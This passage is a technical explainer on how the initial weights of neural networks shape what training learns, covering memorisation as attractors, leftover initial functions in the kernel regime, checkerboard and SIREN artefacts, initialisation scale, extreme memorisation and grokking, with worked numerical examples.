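Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved that the same can happen with images. For any training set, there is a two-layer ReLU network that has an arbitrarily small average copying error and for which every training example is an attractor. The identity function and memorisation are therefore less opposed than the scores from the single-image experiment suggest, because a network that scores nearly 1 for closeness to the identity function could still store its training image as an attractor.

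The 2018 paper also considers the size of the initial weights. Training leaves part of a linear network's initial weights unchanged, as in the earlier example with the input (1, −2). If the initial weights are small, this part hardly affects the output, and the network mostly returns combinations of its training images. If they are large, this part dominates the output, and the result is what Radhakrishnan and colleagues call noisy memorisation.

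They also proved that a linear convolutional network with 3×3 filters needs at least s − 1 layers to memorise an arbitrary image s pixels wide, however many filters each layer has. For a 28-pixel image, that is 27 layers. A 5×5 filter reaches twice as far, so the same reasoning gives a minimum of 14. This is close to the depth of about 15 layers at which the networks of Zhang and colleagues began to drift towards the constant function. The match may be a coincidence, because the proof covers only linear networks, and a ReLU network can draw its 7 from the borders without using the input.

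In a follow-up paper, *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019) trained fully connected autoencoders on 100 black-and-white images. They drew every initial weight uniformly between −a and a, testing five values of a from 0.01 to 0.15 with each of six nonlinear functions. They chose this range to cover PyTorch's default, Xavier and Kaiming initialisation. For example, in a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, the uniform versions of these schemes set a to about 0.031, 0.054 and 0.077.

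Attractors appeared in every setting where training reached a sufficiently low loss, so storing training images does not depend on one particular scheme, at least in fully connected networks. But this experiment could not detect the kind of difference that Zhang and colleagues described, because two networks could both store their training images as attractors even if one returned clean copies of new images and the other returned images with heavy artefacts. The experiment also used the same range for every layer and did not include orthogonal initialisation.

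The 2019 paper includes a separate proof for a single training image, which makes it possible to calculate how the initial weights affect memorisation. The proof covers a network with one hidden layer and initial weights that line up with the training image and are the same for every hidden unit. No ordinary scheme would draw such weights, but they make the training simple enough to solve.

Take two hidden units that use the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, and scale the training image to length 1. Two numbers then describe the whole network. One is v, the weighted sum that each hidden unit receives from the training image, and the other is u, the strength of each unit's outgoing connection. Training stops when the network returns the training image exactly:

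2 × u × sigmoid(v) = 1

Many pairs of u and v satisfy this equation. The starting values decide which one training reaches, because gradient descent with very small steps keeps the quantity u²/2 − v − eᵛ constant. After training, a slightly brighter or darker version of the image produces an output whose deviation from the image is multiplied by:

v × (1 − sigmoid(v))

Radhakrishnan and colleagues worked out the case in which u and v both start at 1. Training ends with u ≈ 0.70 and v ≈ 0.93. Each pass through the network then multiplies the deviation from the training image by 0.26, so the image is an attractor.

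If v starts at −4 instead, the same equations give u ≈ 2.57 and v ≈ −1.42 after training, and the factor is about −1.14. An image slightly brighter than the training image then comes out too dark, with an error 14 percent larger than the input's. The error grows with each pass, so the training image is not an attractor. Both networks reproduce the training image perfectly, and only their starting values were set differently. The second start is extreme, which may be why the experiments with ordinary random weights did not produce such cases.

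Radhakrishnan and colleagues also question whether copying new images is the right goal for an autoencoder, since the identity function does this perfectly without training and contains no information about the data. They propose testing instead whether a network can restore a damaged training image. The identity function fails this test because it returns the damaged image unchanged. A ten-layer network that stored 500 photographs as attractors restored them far more often than expected by chance, even with half of the image corrupted.

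## Where do noise and artefacts in the trained function come from?

Some of the noise in a trained network's output comes from its initial weights. Gradient descent moves the weights only in directions that the training data determine, so the components of the initial weights in other directions remain unchanged.

In the earlier example of a linear unit trained on the input (2, 1), training could not change the response to the perpendicular input (1, −2). Whatever the unit's starting weights, they are the sum of a part along (2, 1), which training corrects, and a part perpendicular to it, which training leaves unchanged.

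### A single layer trained to copy one image

A fully connected layer with no ReLU that maps 784 pixels to 784 pixels is a row of 784 such units, one for each output pixel. Zhang and colleagues used this to prove their first theorem, which covers one layer without bias terms, trained by gradient descent to copy one image. If W₀ is the matrix of initial weights, the trained layer computes:

output = (part of the input along the training image) + W₀ × (rest of the input)

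The gradient for each unit is its error times the training image, so training changes every row of the weight matrix by a multiple of that image. Only one matrix that training can reach reproduces the training image, and multiplying it by a new input gives the formula.

We can check this by hand with two pixels. Let the training image be (3, 1), and let the rows of W₀ be (0.5, −0.5) and (1, 0). The test input (4, −2) is the sum of the training image (3, 1) and a perpendicular part, (1, −3). The trained layer returns the first part unchanged and multiplies the second by W₀, which gives (0.5 + 1.5, 1) = (2, 1). The output is (5, 2), whereas the identity function would return (4, −2) and the constant function (3, 1).

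For real images, W₀ turns the part of the input not seen in training into noise. In the experiments, when the input blended the training digit with another digit, the output was the training digit mixed with white noise. For the other test images, the output looked random.

With more training images, the initial weights can add less noise. The layer copies any weighted sum of the training images and applies the initial weights, W₀, to the rest of the input. With 100 independent images, W₀ still determines how the layer responds in 684 of the 784 directions. Even 60,000 handwritten digits don't cover every direction, because the corner pixels are black in every digit, so training doesn't constrain how the layer responds to a pattern in the corners. This fits the finding that fully connected networks trained on all 60,000 digits still failed on images that were not digits.

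### How much noise each scheme leaves

The theorem makes it possible to compare schemes by their noise energy, which is the squared length of the noise in the output. Each output pixel is a random weighted sum of the unseen part of the input, so its mean square is the weight variance times the squared length of that part. Adding up the output pixels gives:

noise energy = fan-out × weight variance × energy of the unseen part

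The table shows the results for 784 inputs and 784 outputs, as multiples of the energy of the unseen part. The last column gives the average squared difference from a perfect copy, in the same units.

| Initial weights | Weight variance | Energy the layer returns for the unseen part | Squared copying error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiming | 2/784 | 2 | 3 |
| Xavier | 1/784 | 1 | 2 |
| Orthogonal, gain 1 | 1/784 | exactly 1 | 2 |
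| PyTorch's default | 1/2,352 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| All zeros | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Identity matrix | none | exactly 1 | 0 |

The values for Kaiming, Xavier and PyTorch's default are averages over random draws. With 784 outputs, a single draw is usually within about 5 percent of the average. The orthogonal value is exact because the matrix preserves length, although the direction of the noise is random. With a gain of √2, orthogonal noise would have an energy of exactly 2.

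Suppose a test image has a quarter of its energy in the direction of the training image. The layer copies that quarter correctly and turns the rest into noise. The noise has six times the energy of the correct part under the Kaiming scheme, three times under Xavier, and the same energy under PyTorch's default.

An all-zero start gives no noise, and it works here because a single layer has no hidden units that could stay identical. But the layer doesn't learn the identity function, because it drops the unseen part of every input and returns a brighter or darker version of its training image. Only starting from the identity matrix gives perfect copies, because W₀ then returns the unseen part unchanged. Training changes nothing in that case, since the layer is already correct.

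### Why a single convolution can escape its start

A convolutional layer uses the same few weights at every position, so a single image constrains them with many equations, one per position. Each equation requires the filter to return a pixel when applied to the patch around it.

For example, a one-dimensional filter with three weights can be trained to reproduce the five-pixel image (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The patch centred on the second pixel is (0, 0, 1), and the filter must output the centre value, 0, so its third weight must be 0. The patch centred on the third pixel is (0, 1, 0), so the second weight must be 1. The patch centred on the fourth pixel is (1, 0, 0), so the first weight must be 0. The filter must therefore be (0, 1, 0), which copies any image, whatever the initial weights were.

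The middle of a uniform image would not be enough to determine the filter's three weights. If every pixel there is 1, every patch is (1, 1, 1), so the weights only have to add up to 1. The filter (0.9, −0.4, 0.5) meets this requirement but distorts other images.

The second theorem in *Identity Crisis* turns this into a bound on the error of a single convolutional layer trained on one image. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the mean squared error is at most:

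m × (m/C − r) / C

Here m is the number of weights, C is the number of image channels, and r is the number of independent directions among the patches. Each output channel has m/C weights. For a greyscale image and a 5×5 filter, m/C is 25, so 25 independent patches bring the bound to zero. For a colour image, which has three channels, m/C is 75. Adding a border of zeros to the training image does not help, because the extra patches contain no new directions.

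The proof bounds two sources of error, both from directions that no patch covers. In those directions, the filter keeps its random initial weights and lacks the weights that copying requires. The error from the initial weights grows with their variance, but the final bound absorbs this variance into its constants, so the theorem cannot be used to rank the initialisation schemes.

With large enough filters, part of the initialisation remains after training. A 29×29 filter has 841 weights, but a 28×28 image provides only 784 patches, so the weights keep their initial values in at least 57 directions. Zhang and colleagues cite the theorem to explain why their five-layer networks copied worse with larger filters, but it accounts for only part of what they saw. With the largest filters, the networks returned the training image for every input, whereas in a single layer the directions not covered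 by the patches would produce noise.

Adding layers also adds free parameters. A middle layer with 128 channels and 5×5 filters has 409,600 weights, far more than one small image can determine. Neither theorem covers such networks. In a fully connected network, training still changes the first layer's weights only along the direction of the training image, however many layers follow. If the later layers are frozen at random values, the output for a perpendicular input is completely random. But if the later layers are also trained, their weights depend on both the data and W₀, so the proof no longer holds.

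### Very wide networks

The argument does extend to deep networks if their weights barely move during training, which is called the kernel regime. The network's output then changes almost in proportion to the weight changes, so the network behaves like a linear model around its starting point. Very wide networks can enter this regime because the required change is spread over many weights.

The central quantity is a kernel, K, which measures how strongly training on one input affects the output for another. For each weight, we multiply the rate at which the output at x changes with that weight by the rate at which the output at x′ does, and K(x, x′) is the sum of these products over all weights. A training step that raises the output at x′ also raises it at x if K(x, x′) is large, but has no effect at x if K(x, x′) is zero.

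With one training input X and target Y, the output at X has to move from its initial value f₀(X) to Y. For every unit it moves, the output at another input x moves by K(x, X)/K(X, X). The trained network is therefore:

f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X))

The same formula holds for many training examples. K(X, X) is then a matrix with one entry for each pair of examples, and its inverse accounts for the overlap between them.

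For a linear unit, K between two inputs is the sum of the products of their matching components. Suppose the unit starts with the weights (3, 4) and is trained on the input (2, 1) with target 5. Its initial output is 10 for the training input and 16 for the input (4, 1). K between these two inputs is 9, and K of the training input with itself is 5. The output at the training input has to fall by 5, so the output at (4, 1) falls by 9/5 as much, which is 9, to 7. Gradient descent ends at the weights (1, 3), which also give 7 at (4, 1).

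Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, proved that wide networks trained by gradient descent stay close to this formula. The gap shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the width. In their experiments on flight, taxi and music data, narrow networks deviated noticeably from the formula and wider ones came steadily closer to it. Their proof also covers training with a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their initial values. This penalty leaves more of the initial function in place, unlike ordinary weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero.

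### The leftover initial function

Rearranging the formula separates what comes from the data from what comes from the start:

f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ Y + [f₀(x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ f₀(X)]

The first term is what the network would learn if its initial output were zero everywhere. The term in square brackets is the leftover initial function, which equals the untrained network's output minus the best reconstruction of that output from its values at the training inputs. It is zero at the training inputs, so it doesn't affect the training loss. In a single linear layer, it is W₀ applied to the unseen part of the input.

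Yaoyu Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), a different team from the one behind the copying experiments, proved this decomposition in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*. They also proved that, if the initial functions average to zero over random draws, the expected squared error is the error of a zero-output start plus the average squared size of the leftover. The table above follows the same rule, with an error of 1 for the all-zero start and 3 for the Kaiming start, which adds noise energy of 2.

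The part of the initial function f₀ that remains after training tends to look like noise because networks in this regime reconstruct smooth functions easily and rapidly varying ones poorly. Training therefore cancels most of the smooth part of f₀ and leaves mainly its fine detail. More training data reduces this remainder, but a wider network does not, because under the standard scaling the initial output has a similar size at any width.

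The same researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of 5,000 units on ten points from a sine curve. It passed through all ten points but wobbled between them, and the formula predicted the wobbles accurately. The formula also worked for Boston house prices, with 400 houses for training and 106 for testing. These tests exaggerate the effect because the initial weights had ten times the Xavier standard deviation in the first test and five times in the second, far more than any common scheme uses.

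### Starts that cancel

If the noise comes from the part of the initial function that remains after training, initialising the network so that its output is zero everywhere should remove it. Setting all the weights close to zero is a poor way to do this, because it also shrinks the kernel K and slows training. Setting only the last layer to zero makes the output zero but changes K, because the earlier layers then receive no gradient at the start.

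The antisymmetrical initialisation of Yaoyu Zhang and colleagues makes the initial output zero without changing K. It takes two copies of the network with identical initial weights, subtracts one output from the other, and scales the result by 1/√2. The copies cancel exactly at the start, and each contributes half of the original K, so together they train as the single network would have, but from a zero output. The copies soon diverge because the subtraction gives them opposite gradients.

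An earlier trick duplicated only the units of the last hidden layer and gave the duplicates opposite output weights. This also cancels the output, but it doubles the last two layers' contribution to K and removes the earlier layers' contribution, because their gradients cancel too.

On the ten-point sine curve, the antisymmetrical start gave a much flatter curve between the points than an ordinary start, and the loss fell much faster. The test error on house prices was also much smaller. A more ordinary test used a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 400 units, trained with Adam. Its accuracy passed 90 percent on both training and test images after one pass through the data. Most of the advantage came early, since what remains of the initialisation shrinks during training.

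Theorists routinely choose initial weights that make the network's output zero, partly to simplify their proofs. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) presents antisymmetrical initialisation as a way to control what gradient descent learns. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (2025) pairs units so that the initial output is zero. Theorems that assume such a start describe networks with nothing left over from the initial function, so they may not apply to a network initialised with plain Xavier or Kaiming weights.

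Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues propose a simpler method, subtracting the untrained network's output from the trained network's output at every input. This requires storing the initial weights and running the network twice. One can also choose the starting function by adding any function m(x) after the subtraction, and m then replaces f₀ in the formula. For the copying task, m(x) = x would give the identity function before any training. A skip connection around the whole network has a similar effect, which helps to explain why skip connections favoured copying in the one-image experiments.

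The leftover can thus be useful if the starting function resembles the target. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues trained a network on one sum of waves and used the result as the starting function for a related sum. The error on the second task was lower than with a starting function of zero, especially with 20 or fewer training points.

### Does this explain the Kaiming artefacts?

The leftover is a plausible cause of the heavy artefacts that Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues saw under the Kaiming scheme. To help judge how plausible, the following table shows the calculated size of the untrained network's output for their convolutional design, with one image channel, 128 hidden channels and 5×5 filters. It gives the typical size of an output value relative to an input value, with zero bias terms and ignoring the image borders.

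| Scheme | 5 layers | 20 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiming | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Orthogonal, gain 1 | 0.11 | 0.0006 |
| Xavier | 0.04 | 0.0002 |
| PyTorch's default | 0.02 | 0.00000002 |

The differences are much larger than in the single-layer table, partly because the factors multiply from layer to layer and partly because of the first layer. That layer has a fan-in of 25 but a fan-out of 3,200, so Xavier initialisation gives it much smaller weights than Kaiming does.

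An untrained five-layer Kaiming network thus produces an output as strong as the image, about 32 times stronger than a Xavier network's. If training cancels this output at the one training image but only partly elsewhere, the remainder would be plainly visible in copies of new images under Kaiming and faint under the other schemes. This matches the reported results, including the strange outputs of deep Kaiming networks, whose initial output doesn't fade with depth.

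But this explanation is a conjecture, because the formula applies only if the weights barely move. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues measured how far the weights of their convolutional networks moved, relative to their initial size. The weights moved in every layer, and in most networks they moved far more in the last layer than in the others. They report this for networks of different depths, not for different initialisation schemes, so it is unclear how far the weights of the Kaiming networks moved. The size of the initial weights partly determines whether a network stays in the kernel regime, where the weights barely move.

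Removing the leftover might also not reveal a clean copy, because what remains is the function that K favours, and the scheme affects K too, by changing how much each layer contributes to it. If the artefacts disappeared when the Kaiming networks were retrained with an antisymmetrical start, the leftover would be the cause, but the paper does not include that experiment. The calculation also predicts slightly stronger artefacts in the orthogonal row than in the Xavier row, but the paper does not describe that comparison.

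### Checkerboards in upsampling layers

Networks that enlarge images are a clearer case, because the artefact is visible before training and has a known cause. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traces the checkerboard patterns in many generated images to the layers that increase resolution.

To double the width and height of an image, a sub-pixel convolution applies four filters at each position and arranges the results in a 2×2 block. An ordinary initialisation scheme draws the four filters independently, so on a flat region of the image they might return 0.3, −0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. Since the input is the same at every position in the region, every block contains the same four values, which creates a regular grid in the output.

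Aitken, Ledig and colleagues (2017), in *Checkerboard artifact free sub-pixel convolution*, proposed an initialisation that avoids checkerboard artefacts at the start of training. For 2× enlargement, they draw one filter by any ordinary scheme and copy it to the other three. All four values in each output block are then equal, so the layer begins by enlarging each pixel into a uniform 2×2 square. They call the method ICNR, for "initialized to convolution NN resize", where NN means nearest neighbour. Unlike identical hidden units, the copied filters diverge during training, because each one produces different pixels and so has different targets.

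To test ICNR, Aitken and colleagues trained networks to double the resolution of photographs, using 350,000 ImageNet images and eight million updates. The network initialised with ICNR learned faster and reached a lower error than the one initialised orthogonally. Its filters looked much smoother for the first two million updates, but by eight million, the filters in both networks had similar patterns.

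Training eventually removed most of the visible difference in the filters, as one would expect with so much data, but it took millions of updates. A shorter run could easily stop while the grid was still there.

Random initialisation is only one source of checkerboards. Some upsampling layers produce them because their filters overlap unevenly, and loss functions that shrink the image can add more. *Fourier-Guided Attention Upsampling for Image Super-Resolution* (2025) still reports checkerboards from sub-pixel convolutions in trained networks and links them to aliasing, in which fine detail shows up as a false coarse pattern. Better initialisation would not necessarily remove these checkerboards.

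### Frequencies in sine networks

The initial weights matter even more in networks that use sine functions instead of ReLUs. These networks, called SIRENs, usually represent a single signal. For an image, the network takes the coordinates of a point and returns the colour there. Ordinary ReLU networks learn fine detail slowly in this task, so Sitzmann and colleagues introduced SIRENs in 2020.

A frequency setting, ω₀, usually 30, controls how rapidly the first layer's waves oscillate at the start of training. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Sparse Strain-Field Reconstruction in 4D-STEM* (2026), which reconstructs maps of strain in materials from electron microscope data, tested other values. At 1, the network was too smooth to fit the data and explained at most 5 percent of the variation. At 30, it captured the features of the map, and at 60, training became unstable.

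The weights in later layers also matter. The original SIREN scheme gives them an effective variance of 2/fan-in, the same as Kaiming initialisation. Combette, Venaille and Pustelnik (2025), in *A new initialisation to Control Gradients in Sinusoidal Neural network*, showed that this is too large for a sine. It keeps the squared gradient constant across ReLU layers because a ReLU has a mean squared slope of ½. The sines in a SIREN have a mean squared slope of about 0.6, so the squared gradient of the output with respect to the coordinates grows by a factor of about 1.2 per layer, or sixfold over ten layers. As a result, an untrained deep SIREN is full of fine ripples unrelated to the signal.

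Those ripples survive training wherever the data do not constrain them. Combette and colleagues trained SIRENs with ten hidden layers on a 128×128-pixel image, then used them to produce the same image at 512×512. With the original scheme, the extra points contained high-frequency noise. With a weight variance of 1/fan-in and zero biases, the growth factor is 1, and the enlarged image kept its sharp edges without the noise. PyTorch's default has the opposite problem, because its growth factor is about ⅓, so fine detail disappears with depth and training is slow. Combette and colleagues can't fully explain why their initialisation keeps the range of frequencies so stable in very deep networks.

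Changing the weight variance by a factor of two would be a modest adjustment for most networks in this section, but in a sine network it makes the difference between a clean image and a noisy one. General-purpose initialisation schemes can do much worse. Many SIREN programs multiply by ω₀ inside every sine and divide the initial weights by ω₀ to compensate. Xavier initialisation omits that division, so with ω₀ = 30 the values entering the sines are about 21 times too large. In tests on audio, *Representing Sounds as Neural Amplitude Fields* (2026) found that performance can drop significantly when sine networks depart from the SIREN scheme.

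An initialisation can also fail because it contains the wrong frequencies. *Spectral Bottleneck in Sinusoidal Representation Networks* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which the initial frequencies do not match those of the target. The network then outputs zero and fails to learn even the parts of the signal that it could represent. The paper proposes adding Gaussian noise to the initial weights, which widens their range of frequencies. *Improving Accuracy and Efficiency of Implicit Neural Representations* (2025) adds such noise to the first two layers only and sets its strength according to the target signal.

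*Jacobi-Anger Method for Deterministic Initialization in Implicit Neural Representation* (2026) initialises the network without any randomness. It breaks the target signal into sine waves, selects the strongest ones, and assigns one of their frequencies to each unit in the first layer. The units start with different frequencies, so the network doesn't need random numbers to make them differ.

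## How does the size of the initial weights change what is learned?

How far a network's weights move during training, and so whether the kernel formula applies, depends partly on how large they were at the start. Changing the initialisation scale, a common factor that multiplies every initial weight, can lead training to a different function even with the same architecture, data and random draw. Large initial weights tend to keep a network in the kernel regime. Small ones have to move a long way, and as they do, the hidden units change what they respond to. Researchers call this the feature-learning or rich regime.

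### Why large weights barely move

A model with two weights, p and q, shows the effect. Its output is (p² − q²) times the input, and p and q start at the same size, so the output starts at zero. The only training example has input 1 and target 1. Gradient descent with very small steps raises p and lowers q by the same percentage at each step, so their product stays constant.

If both weights start at 10, training ends at p ≈ 10.025 and q ≈ 9.975, so each weight has moved by a quarter of a percent. If both start at 0.1, training ends at p ≈ 1 and q ≈ 0.01, so one weight has grown tenfold and the other has shrunk tenfold.

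The kernel K equals 4(p² + q²) here. With the large initial weights, it goes from 800 to 800.01 during training, and a model whose kernel barely changes is effectively linear. With the small initial weights, it rises from 0.08 to 4, a factor of 50.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave a general test for whether the slopes of a network's output with respect to its weights stay nearly constant as the loss falls. Roughly, they multiply the distance between the initial output and the target by the rate at which the slopes change, then divide by the square of the slopes. If the result is far below 1, the loss can fall a long way before the slopes change noticeably. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every initial weight divides the result by 2 for each layer, so by 4 with two layers and by 32 with five.

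That holds only if the initial output is zero or close to it. Otherwise the initial output grows along with the weights, and the number levels off instead of shrinking. For this reason Chizat and colleagues often used paired units with opposite output weights, which also removes the leftover initial function. With an ordinary random start, raising the scale pushes the network towards the kernel regime but also adds a larger random function for training to cancel.

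To measure how much worse networks generalise in the kernel regime, they trained networks of 50 hidden ReLU units to imitate a network with three, using 1,000 examples with 100 inputs each. The error on new examples grew with the initialisation scale until it levelled off at exactly the error of the linear model. In a two-dimensional version, the hidden units of the network with small initial weights turned towards the three directions that the target network used. The network with large initial weights also fitted the data, but its units hardly turned.

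They also tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. A widened VGG-11, a convolutional network, reached 89.7 percent accuracy on test images with normal training. When they multiplied its output by ten million, which works much like enlarging the weights, it reached 61.7 percent. A widened ResNet, which has skip connections, fell from 91.0 to 56.7 percent. Part of the drop comes from the scaled networks failing to fit the training data, on which they reached only 61.0 and 55.0 percent, rather than from learning a worse function among those that fit.

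### A model that can be solved exactly

*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) extends the example above to many inputs and gives a formula for the solution that training reaches. This helps isolate the choice between functions that fit equally well. Each input has a coefficient of the form p² − q², and every p and q starts at the same size, α.

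Take two inputs with coefficients a and b, and one training example with input (2, 1) and target 2. Any pair with 2a + b = 2 fits it. The formula gives a = 2α² sinh(2ν) and b = 2α² sinh(ν), where sinh is the hyperbolic sine and ν is whatever number makes the pair fit. Solving for ν gives:

| Starting size α | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.394 |
| 0.3 | 0.873 | 0.253 |
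| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.097 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 |

Training from large initial weights leads to (0.8, 0.4), the pair that fits the data with the smallest sum of squares. Training from tiny initial weights approaches (1, 0), the pair that fits with the smallest sum of absolute values, which ignores the second input. On the new input (1, −2), the first model returns 0 and the second returns almost 1.

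This happens because each weight grows at a rate proportional to its own size. The training input is (2, 1), so the weights behind a grow twice as fast, relative to their size, as those behind b. A weight that starts at 10 needs to grow very little, so it grows at a nearly constant speed, and a ends up twice as large as b. A weight that starts at 0.01 has to grow a hundredfold, and by the time the weights behind a have done so, b is still close to zero.

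Woodworth and colleagues proved that for any α, training ends at the fitting solution with the smallest total penalty. The penalty on a coefficient β depends on z = β/α² and is proportional to:

2 − √(4 + z²) + z × arcsinh(z/2)

For small z this is close to z²/4, so a large α gives something close to a penalty on squares. For large z it grows roughly like |z| log |z|, only slightly faster than linearly, so a tiny α gives something close to a penalty on absolute values.

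The sparse solution is much better when only a few inputs matter. In that case, a network with small initial weights needs a number of examples proportional to the number of relevant inputs times the logarithm of the total number of inputs, while one with large initial weights needs a number proportional to the total. This advantage disappears if most inputs matter a little.

Reaching the sparse solution can require extremely small initial weights. In the table, b ends up close to α, so a moderately small α is enough. But if the training input were (2, 1.9), the two coefficients would grow at nearly the same rate, and b would shrink only like α to the power 0.1. Bringing b down to 0.01 would then require a starting size of about 10⁻²⁰. Woodworth and colleagues proved that for some problems the initial weights must be exponentially small. Deeper models, which build each coefficient from cubes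 instead of squares, can reach the sparse solution from far larger initial weights.

### The price of a small start

The gradient is zero when all of this model's weights are zero, so a network that starts near that point takes a long time to move away from it. Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, worked out the timing for the same model with many inputs and random data. From a small start, the loss first sits on a plateau, then falls as the model picks up the relevant inputs one after another, on a timescale proportional to log(1/α). Even near the end of training, the loss falls more slowly from a small start than from a larger one, so the start that gives the lowest test error is the slowest to converge.

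From a large start the model fits the data almost at once, in a time of about 1/α², and generalises badly. Without weight decay it stays there. With weight decay it eventually switches to the sparse solution, and the formula for the coefficients' speed explains when. Each coefficient w changes at a rate proportional to:

√(w² + α⁴e^(−2λt))

Here t is the training time and λ is the strength of the weight decay. As long as the α term dominates, all coefficients change at the same rate for a given error, as in a linear model. Weight decay steadily shrinks the α term. Once that term is smaller than w², coefficients grow at a rate that increases with their size, and the model moves to the sparse solution.

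The switch comes at about t = 2 log(α)/λ. With λ = 0.01 and α = 10, that is 460 units of time, although the model had fitted its data after roughly a hundredth of a unit. With α = 100, the delay is 920 units. Squaring the starting size α only doubles the delay, as does halving the weight decay λ.

### From generalising to pure memorising

Ordinary networks show the same effect, though its size varies. Woodworth and colleagues trained networks with 5,000 hidden ReLU units on all 60,000 MNIST digits, starting from Kaiming weights multiplied by various factors and using the best learning rate for each factor. Every network reached 100 percent training accuracy, but the test error was about 1.4 percent for factors up to 2 and about 2.4 percent for factors of 50 or more. Training only the output layer gave a test error of 2.7 percent, so the networks with large factors gained very little from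 training the hidden layer.

In *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020) use "extreme memorization" to mean perfect accuracy on the training images and chance accuracy on new ones, which is 10 percent for CIFAR-10. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. They drew the hidden layer's initial weights from a Gaussian, varied its standard deviation, and always used uniform Xavier initialisation for the output layer. They trained with SGD at a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 256, without momentum or weight decay.

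With sine units, raising the standard deviation of the initial weights took the network from good generalisation to extreme memorisation. The same happened on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Mehta and colleagues suspected that the hidden layer's learning rate might be too low for such large weights. But at a standard deviation of 1, the network memorised over a wide range of learning rates, and beyond a certain rate it stopped learning. Adding two more layers did not help.

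The kernel explains why sine units are so sensitive. If the hidden weights stay near their initial values, the overlap between the hidden values of two images is proportional to:

e^(−σ² × squared distance / 2)

Suppose σ is the standard deviation of the initial weights and two photographs of cats have a squared distance of 100. With σ = 0.01 their overlap is 0.995, so what the network learns from one photograph carries over to the other. With σ = 0.1 the overlap is 0.61, and with σ = 1 it is about 10⁻²². At σ = 1, every image is unrelated to every other, so the network can only memorise its training set.

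ReLU networks also lost accuracy, but far less, and the drop levelled off. Enlarging a ReLU network's hidden weights only multiplies its output, but this still lowers accuracy, an effect Mehta and colleagues trace to the loss function. Classifiers commonly use the softmax cross-entropy loss, which turns the ten outputs into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct class.

When all ten outputs are close to zero, every class gets a probability of 0.1. The gradient is then −0.9 for the correct class and 0.1 for each of the others, so all images of cats push the network in the same direction. When the outputs are very large, the class with the largest output gets a probability of nearly 1. An image that the network happens to classify correctly has almost no gradient. A misclassified image pushes the network away from the class it happened to predict, so two images of cats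 may push it in quite different directions.

The hinge loss and the squared loss gave the same trend. Training with the squared loss became unstable at large scales, so for that loss Mehta and colleagues doubled the standard deviation between runs instead of multiplying it by ten.

They measured how well the gradients of images in the same class agreed, and this agreement fell along with test accuracy. That is a correlation, and the ReLU result has another possible cause: their networks did not start with a zero output, so a larger scale also left more of the initial function in the trained network. They propose dividing the outputs by a larger number, called the temperature, before computing the probabilities. This would undo the effect for ReLU networks if the loss function were its only cause.

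### Grokking

The delayed switch under weight decay resembles grokking in neural networks, where a network reaches perfect training accuracy early but has poor test accuracy for a long time before suddenly generalising. Researchers usually study grokking on modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by a prime.

In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu and colleagues linked grokking to the initialisation scale. They argued that networks generalise when the norm (overall size) of their weights is small. In their account, a network that starts with a large norm first finds a nearby solution that memorises the training data, and weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights until the network reaches a solution that generalises. They induced grokking on image tasks by enlarging the initial weights, and removed it from arithmetic tasks by keeping the weights small.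 In 2024, Kumar and colleagues described grokking as a late transition from the kernel regime to feature learning, which also happens in the solvable model.

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) confirms that networks grok at a characteristic norm when the norm is free to change. Its main experiment instead fixed the norm at various multiples of that value throughout training. Networks held above the characteristic norm still generalised, so the norm does not have to fall to that value first, but larger norms made the delay longer.

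Khanh (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, pointed out that fixing the norm at a higher value also makes the outputs larger, and separated the two effects by changing the softmax temperature. Changing the temperature while holding the norm constant reproduced the full range of delays. With a larger norm, setting the temperature to restore the outputs' original effective size removed 83 percent of the extra delay for one prime and 89 percent for another. This agrees with the explanation Mehta and colleagues gave for ReLU networks. With cross-entropy, most of the harm from large weights seems to come from large outputs, which saturate the probabilities and leave the network with little useful gradient.

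Output size is unlikely to fully explain delayed generalisation. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) compared 30 runs with matched norms and found that spectral entropy, a measure of how many directions the network's internal values spread over, collapsed just before generalisation. The solvable model also shows a delay with the squared loss, which has no probabilities to saturate.

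Grokking also requires the network to memorise quickly. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on half of all possible modular division pairs, varying the models' width from 10 to 1,000. They separately measured how long each model took to memorise an equivalent set of random answers. Delayed generalisation began to appear consistently at about the width where memorising became faster than learning the rule. Narrower models learned the rule without memorising the data first, even when they had room to memorise it. Song and Ye did not vary the initial weights, but large initial weights have a similar effect, since they let a network fit its data almost immediately.

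### Rules and memorised pairs in transformers

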